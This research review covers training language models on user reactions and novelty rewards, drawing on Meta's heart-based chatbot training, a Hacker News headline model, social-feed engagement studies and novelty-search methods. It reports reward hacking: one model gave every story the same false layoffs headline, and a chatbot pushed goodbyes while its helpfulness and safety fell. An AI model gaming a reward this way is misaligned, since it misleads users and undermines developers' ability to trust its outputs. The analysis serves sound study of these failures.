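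Han and colleagues went further by using an approval signal to change the model itself. The signal was the heart that users of the Meta AI assistant can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week, and this link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up. But people who already enjoy the product may both give hearts and return, so the link doesn't show that a model which earns more hearts will keep more users.

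Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a reward model trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. The resulting model scores a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in live tests. However, none of those versions had trained directly on hearts, and the score may be a less reliable guide for a chatbot trained to maximize it.

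The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four drafts, a reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

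| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. The 28% gain is very unlikely to be chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many.

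Measured helpfulness and safety both declined, although Han and colleagues summarize the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness score, which comes from another reward model, fell by about 4% in one version and 16% in the other. The rate of safety violations on prompts meant to provoke them rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. One likely cause is that users rarely give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, so the hearts model gave refusals lower scores. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped.

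The extra hearts seem to have come mainly from a change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

Both heart-trained versions also tended to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, and training rewarded goodbyes as if they caused hearts. The version with the highest weight overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye in response to a string of gibberish messages. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and list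 that version as free of visible reward hacking. But its replies contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Their set-up may have made the problem worse. Each reward model had its own set of messages, so drafts answering a message from the hearts set were compared only on hearts, not on helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions count hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

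### One headline for every story

Kyle Corbitt, the founder of the model-training company OpenPipe, found a much cruder hack when he trained a model to write titles for Hacker News. He described it in a talk, *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025), and in a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. He collected about 100,000 stories with their titles and upvotes and trained a reward model to predict a story's score from its title and text. He then trained a language model to write titles for other stories, rewarding those with high predicted scores.

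At first this worked. The model learned the site's conventions, such as capitalizing only the first letter of a title, and Corbitt, a regular reader, thought the results looked good. Then the average predicted score jumped from about 3 to about 180. The model had begun to ignore the stories and title every one "Google lays off 80% of workforce". The talk put the jump at about step 1,200. In the interview, Corbitt put it at about step 100 and gave the layoff figure as 75%, but the two accounts otherwise agree.

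The reward model's prediction was reasonable on its own. Corbitt conceded in the talk that a story with that title probably would get a lot of upvotes. But people rarely submit a story about databases under a headline about layoffs at Google, so old submissions contain few examples of such a mismatch failing. A reward model trained on them is unlikely to learn that the title must fit the story. Human authors had followed this unwritten rule, but training did not reward the new model for following it.

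Corbitt's remedy was to add a second language model as a judge. It read the title and the story and checked whether the story supported everything in the title. The reward became:

reward = predicted score if the story supports the title, otherwise 0

Setting the reward to zero works better here than subtracting a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 50, the false headline would still have scored 130, compared with 3 for an accurate title. Corbitt reports that training then went smoothly. However, the judge only compares the title with the story, so it would accept an accurate title for a false story.

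He considers hacks like this easy to catch, because a model that has found a trick that raises its score will use it as often as possible, so it shows up in a small sample of outputs. With clients, his team trains for 30 or 40 steps, looks at the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, corrects the judge and starts again, usually three to eight times. His runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so he can afford to repeat them. A developer whose run costs hundreds of millions may have to wait until the next model to fix the mistake.

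Someone reading a sample of outputs will notice a headline that appears on every story, but is less likely to notice that a chatbot asks half as many follow-up questions as before, because each reply looks normal by itself. Han and colleagues found that drop by counting, and they say their manual checks don't scale and can miss finer changes.

### Learning from the next message

A heart reaction carries very little information. Suppose a model proposes an outdoor street quiz, and a resident replies that most of the neighbours are over 80 and can't stand outside for two hours. The reply shows what to change, whereas a heart button would record only that the resident didn't press it.

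Developers have tried to use such replies since at least 2022. Han and colleagues cite JUICER (2022) and BlenderBot 3x (2023), which used people's feedback, including written criticism, to correct a chatbot's poor answers. They also suggest that the mood of a user's next message could serve as a reward, although that would reduce the message to a number again.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) keeps more of the content of the user's feedback. The method runs the model on the same prompt again, this time with the user's follow-up message included, and checks how the probabilities of the words in its original answer change. Training then moves the model towards the probabilities it gives after seeing the follow-up. In the example, words that proposed standing outside would become less likely, and the rest of the answer could stay the same. The method needs no button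 presses from users and no separate reward model to estimate what they disliked.

Learning from follow-up messages suits private conversations better than public posts. In a chat, the next message usually responds to the last answer. Under a public post, many comments respond to other comments, and the few viewers who comment may not resemble the rest. Users can also be wrong in their follow-ups or ask for more flattery, so this training still teaches the model what people want to hear.

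### Old logs and the model's own outputs

In the full loop, a model learns from reactions to its own posts, but most of these systems learned from reactions to something else.

| System | Texts that earned the reactions | Reported test on real users |
|---|---|---|
| Walter | Other people's Bluesky posts | None |
| AdLlama | Ads written by people | 10 weeks, 34,849 advertisers |
| Meta's heart training | Earlier replies from Meta's own chatbot | At least a million messages per version |
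| Chai | Replies from Chai's own chatbots | Groups of 10,000 new users |
| Hacker News titles | Other people's submissions | None |

Training on old logs is cheap and doesn't require showing people bad drafts. But the logs cover only what people or earlier models have tried. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as a single round without live interaction. They suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which would let the model follow new trends and perhaps discover some by trying kinds of text missing from the logs. An idea generator needs that ability more than an ad writer does, because its best ideas should be the ones least like the logs.

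In the podcast interview, Corbitt mentioned a couple of customers who already train a model continuously while it is in use and deploy each new version immediately, though he didn't explain what they reward the models for. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward for ChatGPT also used reactions to the company's own product.

Training on fresh reactions would correct some mistakes and reinforce others. Hacker News readers would soon have stopped upvoting a layoffs headline attached to every story, and a model learning from their votes would have had to drop it. Meta's users, however, gave the most hearts to the chatbot version with the lowest helpfulness score and the most goodbyes, so another round of training on those hearts could well have pushed the chatbot further in the same direction.

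## What do audiences reward online?

Online audiences react most to posts that are surprising, negative or hostile to an opposing group, so a model rewarded for engagement would probably learn to write such posts, at least about politics, even though people often say they would rather see something else. The evidence comes from real audiences, but most of it concerns posts that people wrote and software that chose among them. Unlike that software, a trained model can write new angry posts instead of only promoting existing ones.

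### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement-ranked feed starts with the posts a user is most likely to react to. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all kinds of reaction

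In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). That spring, Twitter published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

Suppose a resident has a 10% chance of liking a post about a soup swap, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The post scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.07, or 0.14. Another post says that soup swaps are for people with no friends. The resident has a 2% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 5% chance of replying to object. It scores about 0.70, five times as much as the first post, even though the resident is a fifth as likely to like it.

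Twitter's formula counted dislike by giving a weight of −74 to a predicted request to see fewer such posts. But most people who dislike a post scroll past it or argue with it, and arguing raised the post's score.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' own opinions. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the results.

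The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent tweets, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much ratings normally vary. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What users rated | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
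| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the most recent ones, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Across all topics, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Rewarding engagement might therefore do less harm in an idea generator that avoids politics than these results suggest. The audit captured a single moment, so it can't show whether such a feed changes people's tastes over time.

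*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on X by asking about values instead of individual posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. An AI model rated how strongly posts expressed the same values. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed values at odds with the user's own.

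Replies are a likely explanation. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and among Democrats slightly conflicted with those values. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But under the weights Twitter published in 2023, seven replies would count about twice as much as 93 likes.

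Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with. That seems too broad, since likes and reposts were far more common than replies and generally went to posts people agreed with. Epstein and colleagues also propose a loop in which angry replies bring more infuriating posts, but their study was observational and did not change the algorithm to test this.

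Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the explanation. He told users that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger. He said X had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X greatly reduced ragebait by changing one weight and could keep using engagement data.

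*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment during the 2024 American election campaign, in which a browser extension changed people's X feeds to show either more or less hostile political content for a week. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A less hostile feed would therefore earn a slightly lower reward if the reward were based on engagement.

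### Novelty and false news

False news spreads further than true news, possibly because it is newer to the people who see it. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organizations had judged each story. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after the researchers controlled for many other factors. The most successful 1% of false cascades, meaning chains of retweets from one original tweet, reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. Bots spread true and false stories at the same rate, so human choices probably account for the difference.

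To measure novelty, the researchers sampled users and collected tweets they could have seen in the 60 days before they shared a story. Software described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. The researchers then scored the story's novelty by how far its mixture was from those of the earlier tweets, which served as the archive, using KL divergence and other measures. False stories scored higher than true ones. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, which suggests that people noticed the novelty.

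This doesn't prove that novelty caused the sharing, because false stories may also be funnier or more shocking. Fact-checked stories also aren't a random sample of news, but Vosoughi and colleagues found much the same pattern in a second set of stories that the fact-checking organizations had not covered.

A re-analysis by Juul and Ugander (2021) changed the interpretation more, by showing that true and false cascades of equal size have largely the same shape. False cascades had seemed to pass through longer chains of people mostly because they were larger. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes their conclusion that the two kinds of news differ "primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process". People who see a false story are more likely to pass it on, which is enough to produce the larger cascades.

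*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* argues that people share news for the same social reasons they gossip, without much concern for whether it is true. If so, a share is evidence that someone found a story worth repeating, but almost no evidence that the story is accurate. A model that proposes street events could get more shares by spreading a false rumour that the council plans to ban them.

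People also become more negative when they try to be original. *Reddit analysis provides new insight into why online groups become more negative* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 2.05 billion comments in 2,150 Reddit communities. Comments grew more negative as threads grew longer, and a rise in how unusual the comments were accounted for the change statistically.

The same researchers, Hongkai Mao and Joshua Conrad Jackson, then tested the cause on 3,685 people. Participants read a news headline and comments left by an earlier group, then wrote their own for the next group. Half could earn five dollars by making their comments as different as possible from the earlier ones, and the other half by imitating them. Comments became more negative with each group when people were rewarded for being different, especially under positive headlines. When people were rewarded for imitation, comments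 became more positive under positive and neutral headlines.

Mao and Jackson suggest that there are more ways to be negative than positive, and that negative comments stand out because positive ones are more common. On Reddit, threads that began negatively didn't keep getting worse, because kind comments were then unusual. The effect of a novelty reward may likewise depend on what is already in the archive. If a model has already posted 50 cheerful ideas for a street party, complaining about street parties could be an easy way to produce something new.

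### Negative headlines and political attacks

The news site Upworthy routinely tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 headline variations from these tests, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

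Visitors clicked about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a 2.3% increase from one negative word would raise that to about 1.53%. A person writing a single headline would never notice the difference, but a model trained on millions of clicks could learn from it, because it would get the same small reward each time it used the more negative word. Sad words attracted clicks, but angry ones had no clear effect, so Upworthy's readers and the users in Milli and colleagues' audit seem to have rewarded different emotions.

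Members of the United States Congress get a much larger response when they attack the other party than they get for their own average post. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025) found this by classifying 4.7 million tweets and 2.4 million Facebook posts by members from 2009 to 2022.

| Reaction to an attack | Twitter | Facebook |
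|---|---|---|
| Likes | +60% | +21% |
| Retweets or shares | +80% | +86% |
| Replies or comments | +79% | +93% |

Posts about helping constituents or working with the other party got less engagement than average. Yet in the surveys and experiments that Kistner and colleagues cite, people approve more of a representative who describes achievements than of one who attacks opponents. They call this mismatch the "social media feedback mirage". Rewarding only likes would reduce the advantage of attacks on Facebook but not remove it. It would help much less on Twitter, because attacks there also earned 60% more likes.

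One reason for the mismatch may be that the people who react aren't typical of the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by senators. Tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. When the researchers showed senators' tweets to a broader sample of Americans, people preferred the constructive ones, if they had a preference at all.

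Online attention may not lead to other kinds of success. Members of Congress average 606 reposts for posts containing personal insults and 244 for posts containing critical policy debate, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute. But PsyPost's *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention* reports that members who use more insults don't raise more money or win by larger margins.

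Candidates' videos also show that a style that predicts engagement can hurt viewers' opinions of the candidate, even without attacks. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) analysed 16,572 Instagram videos from the accounts of state legislative candidates and found that the videos often used the informal visual style that predicts engagement. She then used AI to generate videos that varied the style but kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same. The informal visuals and an influencer's chatty, personal script each made the candidate seem less competent, and neither made viewers feel closer to the candidate.

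Since the message was identical, the loss in Sui's experiments came entirely from presentation. An idea generator could make the same mistake by presenting a sound research plan with jokes that earn likes but make people less willing to trust the plan. Similarly, *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in an experiment with Harris's campaign videos, trendy clips encouraged sharing, while policy-focused ones did more to improve people's opinion of her.

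Audiences differ in how much they reward hostility. The University of Cambridge reports that in a study of American posts, each word referring to the opposing political group raised the odds of sharing by 67%. But Dolan (2024) reports in *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter* that across four Spanish elections, praise for a user's preferred party spread more efficiently than criticism of its opponents. A model trained on audience approval would learn to produce whatever its own audience rewards.

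### Luck in the Music Lab

Even an audience with steady tastes can give similar ideas very different scores, because people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download any they liked.

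Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used this group's downloads as their measure of a song's quality. The other visitors were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and the worlds developed separately. If quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight.

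The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The song "Lockdown" came 26th in the group that saw no download counts. Among the groups that did see them, it came first in one and 40th in another. When the researchers sorted the songs by downloads instead of placing them at random, the gap between hits and failures widened and the winners became harder to predict.

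Most of that luck would enter the reward in live training. If a street quiz gets three early likes and a soup swap gets none, later viewers may favour the quiz because of those likes, and training will then reward the quiz as the better idea. Collecting more likes on the same post doesn't fix this, because the later likes depend on the early ones. Engineers could hide the counts until people have voted, or show the same idea to several separate groups and average the results.

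In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the displayed ranking of songs partway through the experiment, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs' actual popularity then came to match the false ranking. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Fake early votes could likewise train a model to produce ideas that its audience likes less.

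### People learn from likes too

People also adjust their posting to the approval they get, so some of the posts an AI model learns from already come from a similar feedback loop. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. It modelled each person as learning the average rate at which posting earned likes. The model predicted that people would post again sooner when this rate was high, because waiting meant missing out on likes, and the timing of their posts fitted this prediction. In an experiment with 176 participants, the researchers controlled the number of likes and found that more frequent likes caused people to post sooner.

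Likes can also change what people write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Doubling the feedback on one day predicted only a 2% to 3% increase in outrage the next day, but small increases can accumulate. Two experiments with 240 people supported a causal effect. People also copied the tone of those around them, and they responded less to likes in networks where outrage was already common.

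Politicians appear to learn the same way. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) found in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* that incivility in Congress members' tweets rose by 23% over a decade, and that members became ruder after their rude tweets earned more likes and retweets. According to The Psychologist, incivility showed no similar rise in their speech on the House floor, so a general decline in manners is an unlikely explanation.

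However, politicians don't always write about the topics that earn the most engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied over 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns and abortion earned far more engagement, but candidates mostly wrote about the issues voters cared about most, such as the economy and health care. Candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive issues were no more likely than others to raise them. Likes may therefore affect politicians' tone more than their choice of subject.

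Ramaswamy and Bailey give two reasons for this restraint. Divisive issues bring less additional engagement the more a candidate uses them, and candidates must answer to voters. Diminishing returns could also restrain a model, but a model doesn't answer to voters, so its designers would have to replace that restraint by rewarding something besides engagement.

### When engagement rewards produce quality

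*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement. They can spend effort on quality, which readers value, or on tricks such as clickbait, which readers dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Readers ignore anything that would leave them worse off.

In a simple version, q is the amount of quality, g is the amount of gaming, meaning tricks, and γ is the cost of one unit of tricks:

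engagement = q + g

reader's benefit = q − g + 1

creator's cost = q + γg

The 1 is what a reader gets from the topic alone. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a creator with a fixed budget maximizes engagement while keeping the reader's benefit at zero or above.

| Budget | Cost of tricks, γ | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
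| 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1.4 | above 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Creators with larger budgets increase both quality and clickbait, because readers tolerate more clickbait when the content is better. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the two rise together in their full model, and they find the same pattern in Twitter data. Readers gain nothing from the extra quality, because the added clickbait cancels out its benefit.

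Making tricks harder to use can also backfire. When the effort they require rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the creator still uses them but has less effort left for quality, which falls from 1.0 to 0.6. In the full model too, the average quality of what people consume can fall as tricks require more effort. Readers can even be worse off than if the platform recommended content at random.

Engagement does reward quality here, for two reasons. First, readers can leave, so a creator needs some quality to keep them. If they couldn't, the creator in the first row would spend the whole budget on seven units of tricks and produce no quality. Second, once a unit of tricks costs more than a unit of quality, the creator stops using tricks. A language model can write a misleading first line as easily as an honest one, so designers would have to add that cost themselves, for example by penalizing unsupported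 claims, as Corbitt did with his headline writer. The result also relies on readers being able to tell when content isn't worth their time, and someone who likes a post after reading only its first line can't tell yet.

### The case for engagement data

Engagement data records what people do, and platforms collect it constantly without surveys. It also contains information about quality. In the Music Lab, the best songs rarely failed even when visitors copied one another, and users in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the engagement algorithm's tweets overall. Surveys have a different weakness, because people may describe the reader they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should prioritize. Their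 answers are useful for setting a feed's aims, but don't prove that the young adults would regularly use such a feed.

Milli and colleagues also found a problem with giving people what they ask for. Each user had rated roughly 20 tweets, and the researchers simulated a feed of the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also had fewer tweets from the other side.

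A reward based on survey answers could therefore teach a model to flatter its readers' politics, while a reward based on replies might teach it to provoke them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the simulated feed had much less hostility towards the other side and no longer increased users' exposure to their own side. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and users might have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents if any had been available. Another way to address the problem is bridging, which gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree.

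## How is novelty measured and rewarded?

How well a novelty reward works depends on how designers measure the distance between ideas. With a very simple measure, maze robots rewarded for novelty reached the goal far more often than robots rewarded for approaching it. For text, the usual measures give high scores to nonsense and low scores to some real changes of meaning. Recent training methods therefore reward novelty only together with quality. These methods have made language models' answers more varied and better on benchmarks, but none of the training experiments used a live audience.

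### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards an output only for being unlike earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, defined the novelty score of an output x as its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k outputs most similar to x, taken from the current population and the archive. Suppose k is 2 and the archive holds points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. A candidate at 1.5 is 0.5 away from both 1 and 2, so it scores 0.5. A candidate at 6 is 4 away from both 2 and 10, so it scores 4.

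An output joins the archive if its novelty score passes a threshold. Lehman and Stanley raised the threshold by 20% when more than four outputs joined during 2,500 tests, and lowered it by 5% when none did. The archive makes the search less likely to return to kinds of output it has already explored.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network that evolved over the run. A robot had 400 time steps to cross a maze. The ordinary reward was based on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. The novelty reward was based only on a comparison of where robots stopped, with k set to 15. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

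| What the robots were rewarded for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |

Even in the medium maze, the novelty reward needed about 18,000 tests on average, compared with 56,000 for the goal reward. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the goal reward keeps robots in them because the real route first leads away from the goal. Under the novelty reward, robots soon score poorly for stopping in a dead end, because the archive fills up with others that stopped there. A robot that gets round one wall then scores well, and its descendants can get round the next. Picbreeder's car image descended from a face in much the same way.

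The last column comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). With two outer walls removed, robots could score as novel by wandering off into empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did not do significantly better than the goal reward. An idea generator resembles the open maze more than the closed one, because a model can always produce a string of words unlike any before it.

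### Minimal criteria and niches

One remedy is a minimal criterion, a test that an output must pass before its novelty earns any reward. In the open maze, the test could require the robot to stop inside the original walls. For street events, it could require the event to be legal and cost less than £200. The criterion keeps out useless novelty, but it doesn't reward improving an idea that already passes.

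Quality-diversity search adds that reason by making similar outputs compete. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described as a grid of niches. The designer first chooses a measure of quality and a few features, such as an event's cost and the number of people it needs, and divides each feature into ranges. The computer fills some cells with random starting examples. It then repeats three steps:

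1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its contents.
2. Measure the copy's quality and features to find the cell it belongs in.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy is better than the present occupant, which it then replaces.

Suppose a free quiz for the whole street gets 0.15 likes per viewer and a free chess lesson for two gets 0.04. A single ranking would drop the chess lesson. MAP-Elites keeps it as the best idea in its cell, free events for two people, until the search finds a better one, perhaps by modifying a copy of an idea from another cell. Mouret and Clune say this movement between cells helps the search find better solutions overall.

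The grid maintains variety only in the features the designer chose. If those features are cost and group size, every cell could end up holding a quiz.

MAP-Elites also stores examples without training a model, and training on the stored examples may not work as well. Ono Filho (2026), in *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on its own solutions to a packing problem, using the best one from each niche. The model's solutions stayed varied but got worse, and outstanding ones became rarer. This was a small experiment by one independent researcher, on a problem where a program can check the answers.

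### A novelty score for text and pictures

A robot's stopping place can be described by two numbers, but a joke or a plan has no such obvious position, so engineers use its embedding. As in Walter's reward, they usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, built an art program that combines concepts such as "rabbit" and "machinery" into a prompt and has an image model draw it. The program scores each new work t against everything it has made before:

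N(t) = ½ × [ (1 − highest text similarity) + (1 − highest image similarity) ]

If the prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest predecessor and the picture has a similarity of 0.6 to its own, the score is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3. The program drops concepts that repeatedly fail to raise the score, but it doesn't retrain any model on the score.

Measuring novelty as the distance to the closest predecessor gives an exact copy a score of zero, whereas averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours can give a copy a positive score. If the archive holds points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 and k is 2, a copy of the point at 10 is 0 and 8 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 4, the same as a new point at 6. Some researchers instead measure distance from the archive's average, one of four measures that *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares. The average here is 3.25, so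 the copy would score 6.75 and the new point only 2.75.

### Where embeddings fail

A familiar work can score as new when only its wording has changed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares books with an index of English works from Project Gutenberg. The index contained *Pride and Prejudice*, yet a French translation of the novel had an average cosine distance of 0.557 from its closest matches, further than four of the ten new books in the test. Distance can also reflect style or the identity of the writer. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) uses embeddings to compare ideas from the same type of model, but avoids comparing them with another model's refinements because differences between models typically outweigh other differences. A generator could therefore earn a novelty reward by proposing the same quiz in a different style.

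Random words score even higher. The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test for people, asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores the average distance between them. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave this test to a range of language models and also scored nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random nouns, though most families scored higher when the researchers told them to maximize the test score.

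Nakajima and colleagues then added a minimal criterion that the nouns must relate to a given cue word, such as "unity". Randomly drawn nouns set the threshold for how related they must be. On this revised test, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less varied words.

People don't seem to treat randomness as originality. When Artiles and colleagues asked 50 people to compare pictures for originality, those built from random concepts came last, behind those built from concepts supplied by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Yet in longer runs of the same program, measured by embeddings, random choice returned to areas it had already covered in 48% of rounds, compared with 72% for GPT-4o, so a reward based on embeddings would have favoured the random pictures.

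Real changes of meaning, meanwhile, can have little effect on cosine distance. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* says the measure is poor at capturing a negation inside a longer passage. A notice that the street party will go ahead could therefore score as almost identical to one saying it won't. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a sentence and its opposite appear in much the same contexts. Extra training on negated sentences helps, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) warns that it may make embeddings worse at other tasks.

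Measuring novelty by distance from earlier ideas also underrates new combinations. A quiz at which the teams swap soup is close to both a quiz and a soup swap. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* found this problem in a measure that counts an idea's links to earlier ones, since a creative combination may have many. Ideas in crowded fields are also at a disadvantage. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) describes a score for research ideas based on the distance to the five most similar past abstracts. Typical distances differ between fields, so a routine idea in a sparse field can outscore a real advance in a crowded one.

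Measures based on unusual wording do no better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found little to no correlation with people's judgments of novelty. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, cites a study in which about 91% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences did not strike experts as creative. When he tried to make a model pick less likely words, the share of new four-word sequences roughly doubled, but the ideas did not detectably change.

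### New compared with what?

Designers must also decide whether to compare an idea with the other drafts in its batch, the model's past outputs or what already exists in the world. *IDEAFix* (2026) gives each idea three separate scores, comparing it with the others in its list, with common ideas that the model gives in response to a plain prompt, and with everything the model has produced for the same task. An idea can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

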